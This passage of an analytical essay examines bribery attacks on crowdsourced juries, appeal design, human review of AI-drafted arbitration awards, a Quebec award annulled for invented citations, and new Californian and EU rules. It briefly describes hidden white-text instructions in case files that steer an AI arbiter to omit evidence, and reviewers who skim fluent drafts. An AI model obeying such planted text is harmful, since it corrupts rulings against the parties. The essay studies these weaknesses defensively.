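| Most others vote for buyer, with promise | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote for seller, with promise | $0 | $10 |

Given the seller's promise, a vote for the seller pays better whatever the other jurors do. If all the jurors reason this way, the seller wins unanimously and owes them nothing. Jurors don't need to expect the attack to succeed, because the seller bears the risk of failure. They do need to believe that the seller would pay. Buterin points out that a smart contract or a trusted escrow provider could guarantee payment, so an honest escrow agent can make the bribe credible.

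DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* brought the post to the forum LessWrong, where a commenter doubted that taking the bribe is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. The doubt has some basis in a small jury. Suppose three of five jurors vote for the buyer and two for the seller. The two who voted for the seller collect $11 each, so the seller loses the case and $22. None of the other three gains by switching, because that would give the seller the majority and cancel the $11 payments. This outcome is stable once the jurors reach it, but they would have to agree on which two vote for the seller.

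Buterin considers a version of this in which jurors deliberately split their votes, say 60 to 40, to collect the fee and some of the bribe. He thinks it fails because each juror gains by favouring the bribed outcome more, and if they all do, the majority changes.

He also considers letting each round of voting decide who earned the previous round's reward. The attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too. But if the attacker pays everybody in one distant round, jurors in the earlier rounds will expect that and vote the way the attacker wants.

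Buterin prefers a simpler fix from Paul Sztorc, in which jurors put down large deposits and a closer vote puts more of the money at risk. In a near tie, the minority loses its whole deposit. A bribe then has to exceed the deposit rather than just the fee, which raises the sum an attacker must be able to promise, though an attacker who wins still gets it all back. According to a follow-up post, the Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), such schemes stay exploitable by anyone large enough.

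Larger juries may not be harder to bribe. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) analyses bribes to the miners who keep a blockchain running. An attacker can arrange the bribes so that each miner's choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds, and a small miner bears little of the damage if it does. Both conditions also hold for a juror who is one of hundreds, so adding jurors can make a paid jury cheaper to bribe, even though adding judges with different weaknesses makes a panel harder to fool.

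### Kleros's appeals

Kleros, the service that handles Lemon's disputes, requires jurors to stake a deposit and counters the attack by allowing appeals. Each appeal goes to a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. The final ruling determines who voted correctly at every level, so a juror who takes a bribe in the first round can lose the deposit months later.

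Suppose each juror earns a $10 fee and risks a $50 deposit. The attacker has to promise at least $61 to each, or $183 for the first jury. To cover all four juries, the attacker needs $3,416, far more than a $200 coffee machine is worth. But the attacker spends that money only if the bribes fail, and no later jury checks the last one.

The honest side also has to pay for the appeals. At $10 a juror, the fees alone come to $70 for the first appeal, $150 for the second and $310 for the third. A buyer with $200 at stake would probably give up after the first or second. Kleros lets outsiders fund an appeal and share in the loser's fees if their side wins, which helps as long as somebody is watching the case.

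The attack has drawn more attention in theory than in practice. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's mining system has the same flaw and has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are honest or unsure that the attack would work.

AI creates a less noticeable problem for these juries, one that requires no bribery. A juror who expects most of the others to consult the same chatbot earns the fee most reliably by voting as that chatbot would. A trick that works on the chatbot would then sway the whole jury, and the system would fine any juror who had read the file and disagreed.

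### A person who signs the draft

Most arbitration bodies prefer to rely on a human signature. At the American Arbitration Association, a person reviews the AI's draft award before it becomes binding. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the tool shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. The article gives no figure for how often arbitrators reject a draft.

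A low overturn rate is hard to interpret. If reviewers overturn 1% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they get. When one draft in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets no sign of a problem.

People do overturn machine decisions when someone tells them which ones to check. In Dallas, human markers changed the machine's scores on many of the tests that the school district picked out for rescoring. An arbitrator signing routine drafts has nothing to indicate which ones need a closer look.

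The protection depends on how often the reviewer forms a separate opinion. Suppose 5% of drafts are corrupt, and a reviewer who decides each case afresh catches 80% of them. If the reviewer always does this, 1% of awards remain corrupt. If the reviewer does it in one case in five and skims a fluent draft in the rest, 4.2% remain corrupt, and those awards are issued under a respected arbitrator's name.

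The reviewer needs the original documents, including any text that is in the file but not visible on the page. A hidden instruction can make the model leave the courier's report out of its summary, and someone who reads only the summary and the draft will not notice the omission, however carefully they read.

In the system that audited Bitcoin transactions, the judge models stopped copying the detector's risk score once they could no longer see it. This suggests it is better for human reviewers to decide a case before opening the model's draft, so that they can't copy it. Having people decide all 10,000 disputes this way at $10 each would cost $100,000 and remove most of the reason for using AI. Having them decide a random tenth would cost $10,000 and give an unbiased estimate of how often people and the model disagree.

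The marketplace can also test the reviewers by planting clearly wrong drafts. With 20 such drafts, a reviewer who catches 80% should stop about 16, while one who mostly skims should stop about three.

### The award with invented authorities

On 22 April 2026, a Quebec Superior Court judge in Montreal set aside an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

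A care centre claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health service. The contract gave the centre 90 days to file a notice of disagreement, but it filed almost three years after the health service refused to pay. The arbitrator heard both sides for half a day and dismissed the claim as late. In support, the award cited one scholarly article and four earlier decisions, none of which existed. The reference numbers it gave for the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

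The court could not overturn the award for being wrong, because a Quebec court may not review the merits of an arbitration. It rejected the centre's argument that the deadline was unlawful, but annulled the award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, under which the person the parties choose may not delegate the decision.

The ruling gives a practical argument for making arbitrators write their own reasons. Judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who edits a finished draft skips that test, because the justification is already written and reads well.

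The court inferred the delegation from the citations, without expert evidence on whether the arbitrator had used AI. The inference is open to question, because an arbitrator could decide a case alone and then ask a chatbot for authorities to support the result. But these were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, and the court thought that checking them might have led to a different outcome. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The new arbitrator may still find that the claim was late.

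The ruling allows arbitrators to use AI to help with research, translation and drafting. The court wrote that an award with a few false references might survive if they had little effect. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely mirrors the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards. Courts elsewhere may therefore find the reasoning useful, though most also require a serious defect or proof that it affected the result.

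Nobody alleged that a party had swayed the arbitrator or the software. The case still matters for incorruptibility, because an arbitrator who doesn't notice that every authority is invented is unlikely to notice that one side has steered the draft. The invented authorities also made the delegation easy to prove. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could have detected it in a draft without glaring errors. A better model would have cited real decisions, and the arbitrator could have delegated just as much without leaving evidence.

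American courts have less power to overturn an award. Bloomberg Government reports that federal law lets them do so only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and that they generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, partly because the sum in dispute was below the court's $75,000 minimum, which would also exclude disputes over small purchases.

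### California's ban on delegation

California's governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), most bills signed in a given year take effect on the following 1 January. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

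The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes the bill as a response to lawyers and judges who had carelessly relied on mistaken AI output. Earlier versions of the bill included a sentence making arbitrators expressly responsible for every aspect of an award, whatever tools they had used, but the legislature dropped it.

Whether the law forbids the American Arbitration Association's system is unclear. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an early version that arbitrations based in California could not use the system, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* expected the bill to make it "virtually unusable". The ban on delegating any part of the process remains. The association could answer that its arbitrators make every decision and the AI only proposes one. But on a plain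 reading, weighing the evidence and drafting the reasons are parts of deciding, so the critics seem to have the stronger case.

The new section on arbitrators sets no penalty for violating it. A losing party would presumably have to ask a court to set the award aside and would need some evidence of how the arbitrator had worked. Before the bill passed, Horton also warned that a categorical state ban might conflict with federal arbitration law.

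### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act allows AI in dispute resolution but classes much of it as high-risk, which brings requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists systems that assist judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. It also lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so many AI exam graders will fall under the same rules, but it does not list reward models. A marketplace's escrow arbiter would probably be classed as high-risk only if its decisions amount to dispute resolution with legal effect.

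Under the draft, a supplier can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person who approves the output, because high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight. If several AI components together influence a decision, the Commission would judge them as one system. This would apply to a design in which one model reads the files and another decides, and presumably to a panel. Narrow procedural or preparatory tools can still qualify for an exemption.

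None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law came into force on 27 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this type.

### What an appeal needs

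A losing party can't challenge a verdict without knowing the reasons for it, so the marketplace has to give reasons even though attackers can also learn from them. It can limit the reasons to the facts it relied on and the rule it applied.

An appeal also needs a record of what the arbiter received. For a language model, that means the original files, the text the software extracted from them, the full instructions, the model's version, and any random numbers used in the run. If the marketplace has kept only the PDF, a reviewer may never see the white text that determined the outcome. Ben Ammar and Shearman advise legal teams to keep audit trails and version histories for all AI-assisted work, and to reserve the right to a fresh human review of material that an AI system has processed.

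An appeal should go to a different decider, because a trick that worked once on a model will probably work on it again. A model from another maker is better, and a person is better still, provided they don't see the first verdict before reaching their own.

Appeals can also make corruption worse. Suppose a seller with a bad case has a 10% chance of swaying the arbiter, and the same chance on appeal. The seller always appeals after losing, but only 60% of wronged buyers do. The seller then wins with probability

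0.1 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 13.6%

so a free appeal has raised the seller's chances by more than a third. In general, if p is the chance of swaying the arbiter and h is the share of wronged opponents who appeal, one round of appeal reduces corruption only if the chance of swaying the appeal decider is below

ph / (1 − p + ph)

The limit here is 6.25%. The three-judge panel with a half-shared weakness would barely pass, at 5.8%. An appeal decider that gives in only 2% of the time would cut the seller's chance to 5.9%.

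Each further free appeal gives a party another try, as in the earlier formula for retries. The marketplace can allow only one appeal per dispute and charge a fee that it refunds to the winner. If a seller has a 10% chance of winning $200 on appeal and the fee is above about $22, the seller loses money on average by appealing. A buyer who is 80% sure of winning would still gain on average, but must be able to spare the fee until the appeal is over. The large seller can easily afford repeated fees, so the marketplace might reasonably charge more to parties who appeal often and lose.
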